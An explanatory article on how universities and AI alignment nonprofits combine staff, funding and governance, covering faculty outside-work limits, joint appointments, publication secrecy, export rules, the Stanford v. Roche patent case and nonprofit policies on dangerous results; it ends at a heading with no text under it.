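# Hybrid arrangements between universities and alignment research nonprofits

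## What universities and alignment nonprofits each offer, and the ways they are combined

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also includes avoiding harmful side effects and maintaining human oversight in its definition. Much of the work is experimental: researchers train or probe existing models and measure how they behave. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI set up, describes a typical problem: a model can do well in training and still act unsafely when its inputs change or somebody writes a hostile prompt. Experiments cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, so theorists look for guarantees. An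 asymptotic guarantee, for instance, is a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behavior falls to a tolerably low level once quantities such as training time and data grow large enough. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for theory and related experiments that launched in June 2026, point out that such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that learn by trial and reward) but not for neural networks.

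Theoretical work of this kind needs mathematicians and time, and until recently it needed little equipment. MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, tells applicants to its theory track that the methods are mainly reasoning and proof, that the work includes finding the right formalization, and that results usually take longer than in experimental research. A theorem's assumptions seldom hold exactly in practice, so to find out whether it applies to a real network, somebody has to train networks, maintain the code and pay for the processors. Lately the theory itself has also become expensive. AI models now do research mathematics, including the 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem, and Resolution's founders plan to spend heavily on tokens, the units of text AI companies use to bill for their models' work.

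Universities and dedicated nonprofits suit different parts of alignment research, and people set up hybrid arrangements in the hope of getting the advantages of both. A hybrid arrangement is any ongoing arrangement in which a university and a nonprofit share people, money, projects or governance for this research.

### What a university offers, and what it costs

A university can give a theorist time that no funder controls. A tenured professor has a permanent post and can be removed only for serious cause, so a mathematician with tenure can spend three years looking for the right definition, even with nothing to show for the first two. The post also comes with students. A doctoral student works beside a professor for several years, and a postdoc (a researcher on a fixed contract soon after the doctorate) often for two more, which is how most mathematicians learn what is worth trying to prove.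 Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, says in Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academia has no shortage of students for AI safety.

Universities also offer scientific credit, because academics referee most of the papers and the committees that hire and promote mathematicians rely on their verdicts. Neighboring departments matter more to alignment theory than to most subjects, because useful ideas may come from statistical physics, economics or cryptography. In late 2025, a University of Sydney institute ran a six-week program that introduced mathematicians to the subject, described in Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*.

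Universities also offer permanence through tenured posts and degree programs, which outlast any grant, but people paid with outside money do not have that protection. At the Fields Institute, a mathematics research center in Toronto, postdocs in AI safety earn CAD$70,000 to CAD$90,000 a year on two-year terms, and the institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* makes even those posts conditional on funding.

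Low pay is the clearest disadvantage of universities. Transformer estimates that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Engineers are even harder to attract because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, staff scientists and research software engineers get neither the pay nor the status of the tenure track. Universities also lose the young researchers who would train the next cohort. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Because the two groups differ in both career length and citations, the comparison doesn't show which factor drives the exits,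 and it covers moves to companies, not nonprofits.

It is less clear that professors need a nonprofit for computing. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no department can match. But testing alignment theory does not require training a frontier model, and Resolution plans only low- and medium-scale experiments. A funder can also supply computing directly to a professor. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project, it offered up to £5 million in cloud credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

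### What a nonprofit offers, and what it costs

The director of a nonprofit can hire an engineer without a faculty vote, a university pay scale or an academic hiring season. Funding can also arrive quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by University of Toronto mathematician and 2026 Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Resolution's grant, described in its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, took six weeks. Both figures measure only how fast the funder decided. Spending the money may take longer, since $52 million of Resolution's $160 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving also makes smaller grants to professors.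 University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports one of $412,500 over two years.

With that money a nonprofit can pay something nearer the market rate. Resolution's founders describe the salaries they offer as "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though they will not match the shares that AI companies offer. A nonprofit can also put its whole staff on one research agenda, whereas a university department would hire across many. It can withhold a result much more easily than a doctoral student who needs a thesis and a job. Some true results are information hazards, meaning that publishing them could help someone cause harm. In alignment, the usual worry is that a better theory of learning would also help companies build stronger systems sooner. The founders of Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit, acknowledged that risk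 in their own research when they announced it in 2023. Resolution will publish openly by default, subject to a review for dual use, meaning harmful as well as beneficial applications.

Nonprofits' dependence on a few donors is an obvious weakness. Resolution is starting with a single funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, so a change in its priorities would affect the whole field. Some organizations have spread the risk, as the title of *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* indicates. Nonprofits can also be long-lived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is more than 20 years old, although it now does public outreach alongside research.

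Insularity is harder to measure. The outlet Transformer describes researchers, funders and friends who share a handful of buildings and seldom send papers to outside reviewers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons that researchers outside academia give for not publishing in the usual venues. One is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. These accounts are testimony and don't show how many errors peer review would have caught. However, they all come from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving and which had little to gain by publishing them.

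Junior researchers may lose the most. Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders concede that this could reduce opportunities for them. A nonprofit with that policy depends on people trained elsewhere, usually at a university. Credit raises a similar difficulty. Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will hold seminars like a mathematics department's but bypass peer review when speed matters, and in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* Tsimerman says that its people "really aren't interested in credit at all". A postdoc looking for a permanent job needs credit more than a Fields Medalist does. The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a theory nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, seem aware of this. They too prefer early sharing to being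 first in print, but they promise to support junior researchers' credit and careers. Universities could also help. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls on departments to change their incentives and to give credit for work in large collaborations.

### Five hybrid forms

Most of the better-known organizations are not legally hybrids. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, names seven research institutes, and only one, CHAI, is part of a university. Universities and nonprofits are usually linked in the following ways.

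- A joint appointment is one person's holding of formal posts at a university and at another organization, with time and pay divided by agreement. Yoshua Bengio, the University of Montreal professor whose launch of the safety nonprofit LawZero is the subject of PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*, has a role on each side, though only an agreement on time and pay would make that a joint appointment in the strict sense.
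- A hosted center is legally part of a university, but outside philanthropy pays for most of it. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, began with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, whose staff hoped that an academic home would secure the subject's place within machine learning.
- A support nonprofit is a charity that buys, hires or pays for things on behalf of a university research group, as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) does.
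- A spun-out nonprofit is an independent research organization that members of a university group found, or that others found to work beside one. Timaeus took its agenda from Daniel Murfet, who was then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne.
- A joint project leaves both institutions as they are and pairs their people on a piece of research, typically professors' theory with a nonprofit's engineers. A looser example is the Mathematics for AI Safety program that the Fields Institute runs with the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence, whose affiliated researchers help to mentor the postdocs.

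One person or group can use several of these arrangements at once. A leave of absence is simpler: a professor stops working for the university for an agreed period but keeps the post. Hemmadi (2026) reports that Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI before MAISI announced its new scientific director.

### Grants, overhead and divided time

Direct costs, such as a postdoc's salary, travel and computing, belong to one project. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the costs of running the institution, such as buildings, accountants and lawyers. A university charges them to a grant as a percentage of the direct costs. If the rate is r and applies to all direct costs, a total grant of T leaves T/(1 + r) for the research. At a hypothetical rate of 50 percent, a $150,000 grant pays for $100,000 of work. A nonprofit also has to pay for rent and accountants,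 so a funder does not save the full difference when the nonprofit's stated rate is lower.

A gift comes with few conditions and little reporting. A sponsored grant is a contract with a budget, deliverables and overhead, and it names a principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the work. The difference matters in theoretical research, where the original question often turns out to be the wrong one. A professor can change the question freely under a gift but may need permission under a sponsored grant.

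A conflict of commitment arises when outside work, paid or unpaid, takes time or loyalty that a professor owes the university. For example, a professor who directs a nonprofit two days a week without pay may have a conflict of commitment. Owning shares in a company that could profit from the professor's research is a conflict of interest instead, even if the shares take up no time.

### Seven tests

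An arrangement that keeps the advantages of both homes should do well on each of these questions.

1. Senior researchers' time: how much of a professor's working week goes to alignment, after teaching, committees and fundraising?
2. Access to students: can the group supervise doctoral students and postdocs, and do they stay in the field?
3. Scientific credit: does the work count when a junior author applies for an academic job?
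4. Engineering and computing: can theorists get experiments built, by people who have a reason to stay?
5. Speed of spending: how long does it take to turn a donation into a signed contract or a running experiment?
6. Control of the agenda: who can change the research direction or hold back a dangerous result, and who can overrule them?
7. Survival: does the work continue when the founder leaves or the main funder stops paying?

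Universities usually offer time, students and credit, while nonprofits usually offer engineering, speed and a single agenda. In either place, survival is uncertain once salaries depend on outside money. Gaining one advantage can also mean losing another. For example, a professor who resigns to direct a nonprofit can work for it full time but may lose the right to supervise students.

### What kinds of evidence exist

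Written rules, such as university policies on outside work, show what an institution permits but not how often it enforces them. Tax filings and grant records give amounts and dates, which settle some questions about speed and dependence, but they don't show whether the research was good. Case histories can explain why an arrangement lasted or broke down, though they come mostly from the people involved, and quiet successes leave less of a record than closures. Author lists show who worked together on published papers, but not which collaborations failed or who did which part. Older institutes in basic science have decades of history and have outlived their founders, but they developed without today's competition for AI researchers or the belief that the work may have only a few years to matter.

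No controlled comparison of universities and nonprofits exists. It would require groups with similar ability, problems and funding, assigned to one or the other by something other than their own preference. In practice, researchers choose where to work. A mathematician who gives up tenure for a nonprofit probably has a different appetite for risk, and different beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive, than one who stays, and those differences may explain any difference in their later work. The Alignment Project comes closest to such a comparison. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and UK AISI lists both the nonprofit LawZero and professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford among the recipients. But reviewers selected the projects on merit, the recipients are working on different problems, and the awards were announced only in February 2026.

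## University rules on professors' outside work

A professor who wants to work for an alignment nonprofit must follow the university's rules on outside activities, which exist mainly to prevent conflicts of commitment. The University of California (UC), Stanford and MIT allow about a day of outside work a week. None of the three entitles a full-time professor to spend half of each week running a nonprofit's research, but all can make exceptions.

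### The limits at three universities

The University of California's *General University Policy Regarding Academic Appointees* (2022), a draft of the rules that took effect in July 2024, lets professors on nine-month contracts spend 39 days a year on outside professional work and those on twelve-month contracts spend 48. UC Merced's *An Overview of APM 025 Conflict of Commitment and Related Policies* gives the same limits in hours, 312 and 384. Nine months contain about 39 weeks, so the 39-day limit allows about one day a week, or 20 percent of full-time work. The 48-day limit is 18 percent of a year's 260 weekdays, and closer to 20 percent after vacation.

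Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* limits professors to 13 days of consulting in each 13-week quarter, or 20 percent of weekdays. Professors who consult by the hour may use 130 hours a quarter, the equivalent of 25 percent of a 40-hour week, because Stanford assumes that professors work long days. MIT allows professors to spend up to 20 percent of their working time on outside work and does not ask them to report hours or days.

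The universities differ more over management posts and leave. The terms below also draw on Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment*, MIT's *7.5 Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief* and the December 2025 version of MIT's *Key Policy Guidelines*. MIT issued a newer version of the guidelines in November 2026.

| | UC | Stanford | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval in advance | Outside employment, research or grant administration; founding a company; managerial posts | Outside jobs or affiliations that resemble the Stanford job; founding an organization; most board seats | Posts at other academic or research institutions |
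| Executive post at a nonprofit | Possible with approval | Normally only on a full leave of absence | Only on sabbatical or leave |
| Sabbatical | Day limits still apply | Day limits still apply; no management posts | Executive titles allowed |
| Unpaid leave | No day limit, but approval still needed | No day limit; approval needed for similar work | Normally one year; the dean can add a second, and the provost more in extraordinary cases |

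A nonprofit's charitable status makes little difference to these rules. MIT applies its ban on titles such as CEO and President to every type of organization, and UC counts unpaid work the same as paid work. Stanford is more lenient in one respect, because it counts service to an American charity for no more than a modest honorarium as "professional service", which does not use up consulting days. An unpaid adviser to an alignment nonprofit might qualify, but an unpaid director would not, because Stanford's ban on management also covers professional service. Stanford tells full-time professors to refuse even the title "director", though "Chief Scientific Advisor" is acceptable.

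Stanford also bars professors from directing a research program at another institution if Stanford could host it, according to its *Conflicts of Interest Overview*. This rule particularly affects theorists. A mathematician who mostly needs colleagues and a whiteboard would find it hard to argue, as an experimentalist might, that Stanford lacks the necessary equipment.

### A mathematician who wants half of each week

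Suppose a tenured mathematician on a nine-month appointment wants to direct research at a nonprofit for two and a half days a week. That comes to 97.5 days over 39 weeks, but UC and Stanford allow only 39 days.

The mathematician gives up the least by using *consulting days*, keeping the whole salary, tenure and students, and can charge the nonprofit a fee. But this allows only one day a week at the nonprofit instead of two and a half, and at Stanford and MIT somebody else has to direct the research. UC could approve a director's post within the day limit. Neither UC nor Stanford limits outside days in summer for nine-month professors who take no university pay for those months. Thirteen full weeks of summer work would add 65 days to the 39 from the rest of the year, for a total of 104 of the year's 260 weekdays, or 40 percent. That is close to half the year, but the nonprofit's staff would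 see their director only once a week from autumn to spring.

A *part-time appointment* fits the plan better on paper. The university would pay $100,000 and the nonprofit would have to supply the rest. For a professor who works a fraction F of full time, Stanford calculates the permitted consulting days per quarter as

13F + (1 − F) × 6 × 13,

where 13 is the number of weeks and 6 the number of days that someone might work in an off-duty week. Half time gives 6.5 + 39 = 45.5 days, or three and a half days a week. However, Stanford's conflict policy also caps university and outside work together at full time, so in practice the mathematician gets about half. UC draws a line at 50 percent. Below it, professors need no prior approval, file no annual report and have no day limit, so a 49 percent post carries much lighter rules than a 50 percent one.

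A university doesn't have to offer a part-time professorship. MIT's *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty* treats full-time service as the norm and reserves part-time appointments for special instances. Stanford requires a part-time professor's outside work to be "separate and distinct" from the work done for Stanford, which could defeat the purpose of a hybrid arrangement. A mathematician who studies alignment theory at both Stanford and a nonprofit would have to explain where one job stops and the other starts.

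With *bought-out teaching*, a grant pays part of the professor's salary and the department uses the money to hire a replacement teacher. As a rough guide to the price, when a junior professor at MIT takes research leave, the department keeps 40 percent of the professor's salary for the semester and can spend it on replacement teaching. The mathematician keeps full pay, tenure and students, and can choose the research questions within the terms of the grant. The freed hours still belong to the university, so the mathematician can spend them on alignment research on campus but not on managing a nonprofit's staff. A nonprofit could pay for the buyout, although at Stanford a professor with any outside role at the nonprofit generally could not accept its money.

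In a *secondment*, the university remains the employer and lends the professor to the nonprofit for a fixed period, and the nonprofit usually reimburses salary and benefits. The professor risks little, because pay and tenure continue. The nonprofit can direct the professor's daily work only as far as the contract allows. Unless the secondment is part-time, the professor's students need another supervisor on campus. Both institutions have to sign the contract.

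*Unpaid leave* removes the day limits and, at Stanford and MIT, the ban on executive posts. But the mathematician gives up the whole $200,000, even if the nonprofit needs only half a week. A part-time leave would solve that problem, and the approval form attached to UC's earlier rules included options for both full- and part-time leave. At MIT, professors keep tenure during a leave of one year, or two with the dean's consent, but finding the right definition in a new theory can take longer. At the Harvard Chan School of Public Health, a professor who does not return after a maximum of two years loses the appointment. Leave therefore mostly postpones the choice between the two jobs. MIT also lets tenured professors take a full-year sabbatical at half salary after six years of service and hold an executive title during it, but this covers only one year in seven.

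How a professor's leave affects their students depends on the university. Columbia SIPA expects professors on most kinds of leave to keep supervising students, according to its *Full-Time Faculty Leave Procedures*. Harvard does not allow professors to conduct research at the university during a full-year unpaid leave for a full-time outside post, according to its *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024). This difference may matter more than the salary to a mathematician whose doctoral students are midway through their theses.

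*Resignation* lets a professor work full time for the nonprofit and hold any title there without a dean's approval. The professor gives up tenure, the university salary and, normally, the right to take new doctoral students. Daniel Murfet, whose research agenda Timaeus adopted, left a tenured post at the University of Melbourne. Some universities make it easier to return. Under UW-Madison's *Leave of Absence Policy*, tenured professors who resign can return within two years without a new tenure review, but only if a position is available and both the department and the dean agree.

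### What a joint appointment agreement has to settle

Only a formal joint appointment is designed for a professor to split their time equally and permanently between two institutions. MIT describes these appointments as rare and requires a formal agreement that defines the professor's responsibilities to each institution. Universities have more experience making these agreements with national laboratories and hospitals than with young charities.

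The agreement must first specify who employs the professor. Each institution can employ the professor for a stated fraction of their time and pay that share of salary and benefits, or one can be the sole employer and bill the other. A single employer is simpler for the professor, who then has one pension and, in the United States, one health plan. Joint employment gives the nonprofit more direct authority over its share of the professor's time, but also makes it responsible for payroll and benefits.

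Evaluation is harder to divide, because the department will judge papers, teaching and service when it considers a promotion, while the nonprofit's board will want progress on its agenda. A tenured mathematician can manage both sets of expectations, but they could be dangerous for an assistant professor, since each side may see only half of the professor's output and compare it with that of someone working full-time. The agreement can reduce this risk by stating what share of the usual teaching and committee work the department expects. At MIT, any later change to a professor's obligations has to go through the academic appointment process, so the professor and the nonprofit cannot move from 50 percent to 70 percent on their own.

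The agreement between the university and the nonprofit needs a separate clause on supervising doctoral students. The professor has to supervise them as a member of the university's faculty, because the university awards the doctorate. The two institutions still have to decide whether the students may work in the nonprofit's office, use its computers and write papers with its engineers.

A split appointment also needs terms for how it ends. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which UC runs for the US Department of Energy, shares professors with UC campuses. Under Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, the laboratory and the campus recruit joint faculty together, and the laboratory post ends automatically if the campus appointment ends. The laboratory can end a faculty appointment with 90 days' notice, but if the reason is a lack of funding, joint faculty get 24 months. An alignment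 nonprofit that promised the mathematician the same 24 months would have to keep $200,000 in reserve, plus benefits, to cover its half of the salary, which a nonprofit with a single funder and a two-year grant could hardly do.

### Students, staff and facilities

Without a joint agreement, professors have to keep their students largely out of their outside work. UC is more permissive than MIT or Stanford. A UC professor may involve a student with written approval, which comes from the department chair under the systemwide draft and from the dean at Merced. The rule applies whether or not the professor is paid, and the student's involvement must not affect grades or evaluations. MIT tells professors to avoid involving their current students and trainees. Stanford bars students and postdocs from a professor's outside activities, except in rare cases that both the dean and the department chair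 approve. A Stanford student who wants to take leave to join the professor's organization has to see the dean for independent advice.

Postdocs and engineers have less freedom than professors. MIT does not let postdocs use working time for outside activities, and research engineers need prior approval. A professor can therefore work on ideas with a nonprofit one day a week, but the people who would turn those ideas into experiments usually cannot join.

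Professors also may not use university facilities for outside work, although Stanford allows incidental use. This rule is easy to follow for a theorist who needs only a desk, but much harder for a team that trains networks on a university cluster. UC also counts as compensation any office space, equipment or staff that an outside organization supplies, so a professor may have to report free engineering help from a nonprofit.

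Stanford also normally bars professors who have a role at an outside organization from bringing its staff into Stanford research or choosing it as a subcontractor. This is probably a greater obstacle to hybrid arrangements than the 13-day limit. A professor who advises a nonprofit may need a special exception to work with its engineers on a joint project, while a colleague with no role there can work with them without one.

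### Why universities have these rules

The one-day-a-week limit is older than most of the documents that contain it. The Harvard Crimson's *Conflicts of Interest* (1981) reported that a Harvard faculty council had just approved the first formal acknowledgment of a rule that had been "University common law for many years". The usual justification is that a full-time salary buys a professor's main effort. UC expects its professors to be on campus, meet their classes, talk with colleagues and share committee work, and others have to cover for those who are away. Universities also want to protect students, who may find it hard to refuse a supervisor who asks for help with an outside venture. Stanford accepts that consulting keeps professors up to date and calls its 13 days "a liberal allocation".

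Some rules were written with concerns other than divided time in mind. The University of California's latest revision followed a 2021 audit of foreign influence, and the university's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions* made it explicit that professors need prior approval for appointments at outside research institutes. The requirement also covers a nonprofit in the same city, unless the campus has an agreement with it.

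The objection to such rules is that they push out the researchers who care most. A professor with a mild interest in alignment can advise a nonprofit every Friday, but one who believes the work has only a few years to matter will want to lead it, and at Stanford will have to take full leave or resign. The university then loses a supervisor as well as a researcher. This reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence for it. Professors also leave for higher pay or because they are tired of teaching, and a departure such as Murfet's does not show what would have happened under looser rules.

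The day limits are the easiest part to defend, because a professor's absence hurts students and colleagues whether the other employer is a bank or a charity. The requirement to keep the two jobs separate is harder to justify when both involve the same openly published mathematics. Universities relax this requirement for institutions they trust. MIT exempts the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center, from its usual rules on outside appointments, and Stanford can approve concurrent appointments at other research organizations. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute employs scientists who continue to work in university laboratories. An alignment nonprofit that wants half of several professors' time would therefore do better to negotiate one agreement with the provost than to hire them one by one.

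### How universities apply the rules

Many of the strictest rules contain the word "normally", and UC's chancellors can approve extra days and individual exceptions. Professors at various universities run nonprofits, so some administrators evidently allow it. None of the three universities' policies includes the number of requests, refusals or penalties.

Enforcement depends heavily on professors' own reports. At UCLA, professors certify their outside activities once a year, and a department chair or dean reviews the reports. MIT has no count of hours to check, and according to its *Update History*, it disbanded its faculty committee on outside professional activities in 2015. The penalties can still be serious. Stanford can ask professors who consult for too many days to return salary, and MIT's *Disciplinary Action* lists sanctions from a warning to dismissal.

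Practice can also vary within one university. Stanford lets each of its schools set stricter rules than the university-wide policy. The Harvard Crimson's *Beyond the Yard* (1999) reported that one Harvard school interpreted the university's 20 percent rule as exactly one eight-hour day a week. The article's interviewee also said that few professors used the full allowance. If that is still true, the one-day limit affects few professors, but a mathematician who hopes to direct a nonprofit's research is likely to be one of them.

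## Rules on publication, ownership and dangerous results

When a professor works with an alignment nonprofit, the university and the nonprofit have to agree on who may publish the results, who owns them and whether anyone can hold back a result that looks dangerous. Universities expect their researchers to publish, and many refuse contracts that would let an outsider stop them. Alignment nonprofits have ranged from keeping most results private by default to publishing most of them. A joint project can usually satisfy both sides' rules if the two institutions agree on terms before a doctoral student joins.

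### Limits on secrecy at universities

Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969, current version 2016) prohibits research that requires secrecy, with a few listed exceptions. A project counts as secret if any part of the funding documents is not freely publishable, if an outside sponsor is likely to restrict publication for more than 90 days, or if the project relies so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access could not participate fully. A sponsor may use the 90 days to comment on a manuscript or protect a patent, provided there is no reason at the outset to expect that it will try to suppress the paper or force substantive changes.

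Stanford's Vice Provost and Dean of Research must approve any longer delay. The request must explain the reasons for the delay, identify who will control publication, and include terms that guarantee the researcher can publish within a defined period.

Under *Chapter 1* (2011) of its contracts and grants manual, the University of California normally refuses a contract if the funder would own the results, have the final decision on what to publish or be able to delay publication for an unreasonably long time. The chapter doesn't set a limit in days. Chancellors can make exceptions in special circumstances, but not to allow censorship of the results. Brown University gives outsiders who supply confidential information 90 days to check a draft, but does not let them approve or alter it. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* allows a sponsor 60 days to comment, or 90 days in total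 if the parties also need to consider a patent.

These rules limit what an outsider can impose, but they don't oblige a professor to publish everything. UC's Academic Senate affirmed in 1962 that academic staff have a right to make their results public, but they can choose not to use it. A mathematician can privately decide that a theorem is too dangerous to publish without breaking these rules, but a university would probably break them if it signed a contract that let a nonprofit make that decision.

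Limits on secrecy are stricter for doctoral students. Stanford does not accept secret theses, and a student should not start on a topic that has a substantial chance of leading to one. Professors may not put students on a project whose terms allow delays that could hold up a thesis or the publication of a trainee's work. Secrecy can also hurt professors' careers, because when Stanford decides on appointments and promotions, it ignores any scholarly work that its whole Advisory Board cannot examine.

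### Export rules and open publication

American universities also have a legal reason to avoid secrecy. US export regulations cover certain technology and software, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Universities, which have many foreign students, rely on an exclusion for "fundamental research". Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Research no longer qualifies if the researchers agree to restrictions that protect trade secrets or national security. The definition resembles one in a presidential directive that the White House reaffirmed in 2001, according to SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions*.

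The exclusion depends on the intention to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, warns that once a researcher or institution decides to restrict a result, the regulations apply to any technology or software in it that falls within their scope. The University of California applies the same principle to contracts, so research no longer qualifies as fundamental if the sponsor's review of a draft will include considering whether to withhold publication. A nonprofit that funds a professor and reviews the resulting papers for dual use would be conducting almost exactly this kind of review.

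The practical risk for alignment theory is probably modest. Researchers often don't need a license to share technology that is subject to the regulations, depending on what it is and who receives it. A university could also argue that fear of speeding up AI is neither a proprietary nor a national security reason, so the exclusion still applies. But a university has little reason to test that argument for one grant, because foreign students would suffer if it failed. Stanford does not accept export-controlled information in fundamental research if the access restrictions would put foreign members of the research group at a disadvantage.

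### Ownership and Stanford v. Roche

Under American patent law, an invention belongs to its inventor until they sign it away, even if a university pays their salary. A researcher who works at two institutions can therefore promise the same invention to both. The best-known example is the Supreme Court case *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior Univ. v. Roche Molecular* (2011), usually called *Stanford v. Roche*.

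Mark Holodniy joined a Stanford infectious disease laboratory as a research fellow in 1988. He knew little about PCR, a technique for making billions of copies of a piece of DNA, so a supervisor arranged a research visit to Cetus, the California company that had developed it. Cetus required visitors to sign an agreement. Over nine months, Holodniy and Cetus employees devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, and Holodniy returned to Stanford to test it with colleagues there. Roche bought Cetus's PCR business in 1991 and began selling HIV test kits. Stanford patented the method, offered Roche a license in 2000 and sued in 2005.

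Holodniy had by then signed three documents.

| Date | Recipient | Wording or subject | Effect, according to the appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | Stanford | "agree to assign" | A promise to transfer inventions later |
| February 1989 | Cetus | "will assign and do hereby assign" | An immediate transfer of future inventions |
| May 1995 | Stanford | Rights in the patent application | None, because Holodniy had nothing left to transfer |

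Linn (2009), writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, distinguished a promise to assign an invention from a present assignment in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular*. An inventor who "agrees to assign" an invention has promised to sign another document later. If the inventor never signs it, the university may have a claim against the inventor, but it does not own the invention. An inventor who "does hereby assign" an invention has already made the transfer, even if the invention does not exist yet. Stanford's agreement came first but was only a promise, so Cetus, whose agreement used the second wording, gained full legal title no later than May 1992, when Stanford applied for the patent.

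Stanford could not sue because Roche now owned Holodniy's share of the patents. Stanford replied that it had acquired the rights in 1995 without knowing about the Cetus agreement. Linn rejected this because Stanford had at least enough notice to make inquiries. The weak wording may have reflected Stanford's generosity, since its staff guide at the time said inventors would keep their rights where possible.

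Stanford argued before the Supreme Court that the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 automatically gave it the invention because federal money had paid for some of the research. Seven justices disagreed, because the Act lets universities "retain" title, and a university cannot retain title it never had. The Court did not rule on the wording of the two agreements. Stephen Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, and Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority, had concerns about the appeals court's approach, so a future case could change it.

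Nobody can patent a theorem, so an alignment theorist is unlikely to repeat this dispute exactly. But joint projects also produce software and training methods, and a doctoral student who visits a nonprofit for the summer may sign a standard form on arrival. The university should read that form before the student signs it. A nonprofit that pays for research on campus should expect a license to the results rather than ownership. The University of California generally insists on owning the results of sponsored research, although it sometimes accepts an unrestricted right to use them.

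### Nonprofit policies on dangerous results

MIRI adopted an unusually strict publication policy in 2018. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explained that most of its results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall.

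Soares thought it was very hard to predict which insights would help people build more powerful AI. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed upper and lower bounds. It makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation, so MIRI could safely share such an insight. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to developing systems that recognize cats in photographs, even though it cannot do this by itself. Since the consequences might take years to become clear, Soares favored long delays before sharing insights.

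The policy also had the more immediate purpose of speeding up research. Soares reported that MIRI's researchers held back from ideas that might be dangerous, and thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. This is plausible, but the only evidence is reports from people who already shared the worry. The drawbacks Soares listed are easier to believe, because they counted against the policy. He said MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from visitors, persuade donors and collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems.

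MIRI's leaders later concluded that their alignment research had failed, and in 2024 MIRI turned from technical research toward policy and outreach. This does not show that secrecy was a mistake, because the research might have failed in public too, and outsiders cannot judge work they have not seen. But a university could hardly have taken part under such secrecy, because a doctoral student cannot graduate with results that the examiners are not allowed to read.

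Timaeus was more open about the risks. In 2023 its founders warned of the risk from their own research on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. They also warned that recruiting more scientists to alignment could speed up AI development. They were asking other alignment researchers for advice and promised to set up ways of managing the research risk by the end of the project they were then working on. The promise did not commit them to a particular reviewer or test.

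Resolution, which Timaeus's researchers helped to found, has nearly the opposite default to MIRI's. It plans to publish quickly and openly, subject to dual-use review, partly because this makes it easier to collaborate with other organizations. The founders' launch announcement did not specify who would carry out the review, what would count as dangerous or how long a decision could take, all of which a university would want in writing.

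Security could be a greater obstacle than the review. Resolution's founders expect AI companies to withhold some of their strongest models from general release for long periods. The companies may refuse to share them with outside researchers who lack good security, or may need someone else's permission to share them. A large nonprofit can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution's founders would also like to share their research automation tools with other organizations, but do not yet know whether the security requirements will allow it.

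If a joint project uses an unreleased model for much of its work and the developer gives access only to the nonprofit's staff, a Stanford student could be unable to participate fully, even if the team publishes every theorem. Stanford might therefore treat the project as secret, but its rule refers to confidential data, so someone would have to decide whether a model counts. Stanford already uses its *Openness in Research Checklist* to look for unacceptable terms in nondisclosure agreements.

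### A joint paper that the nonprofit wants to delay

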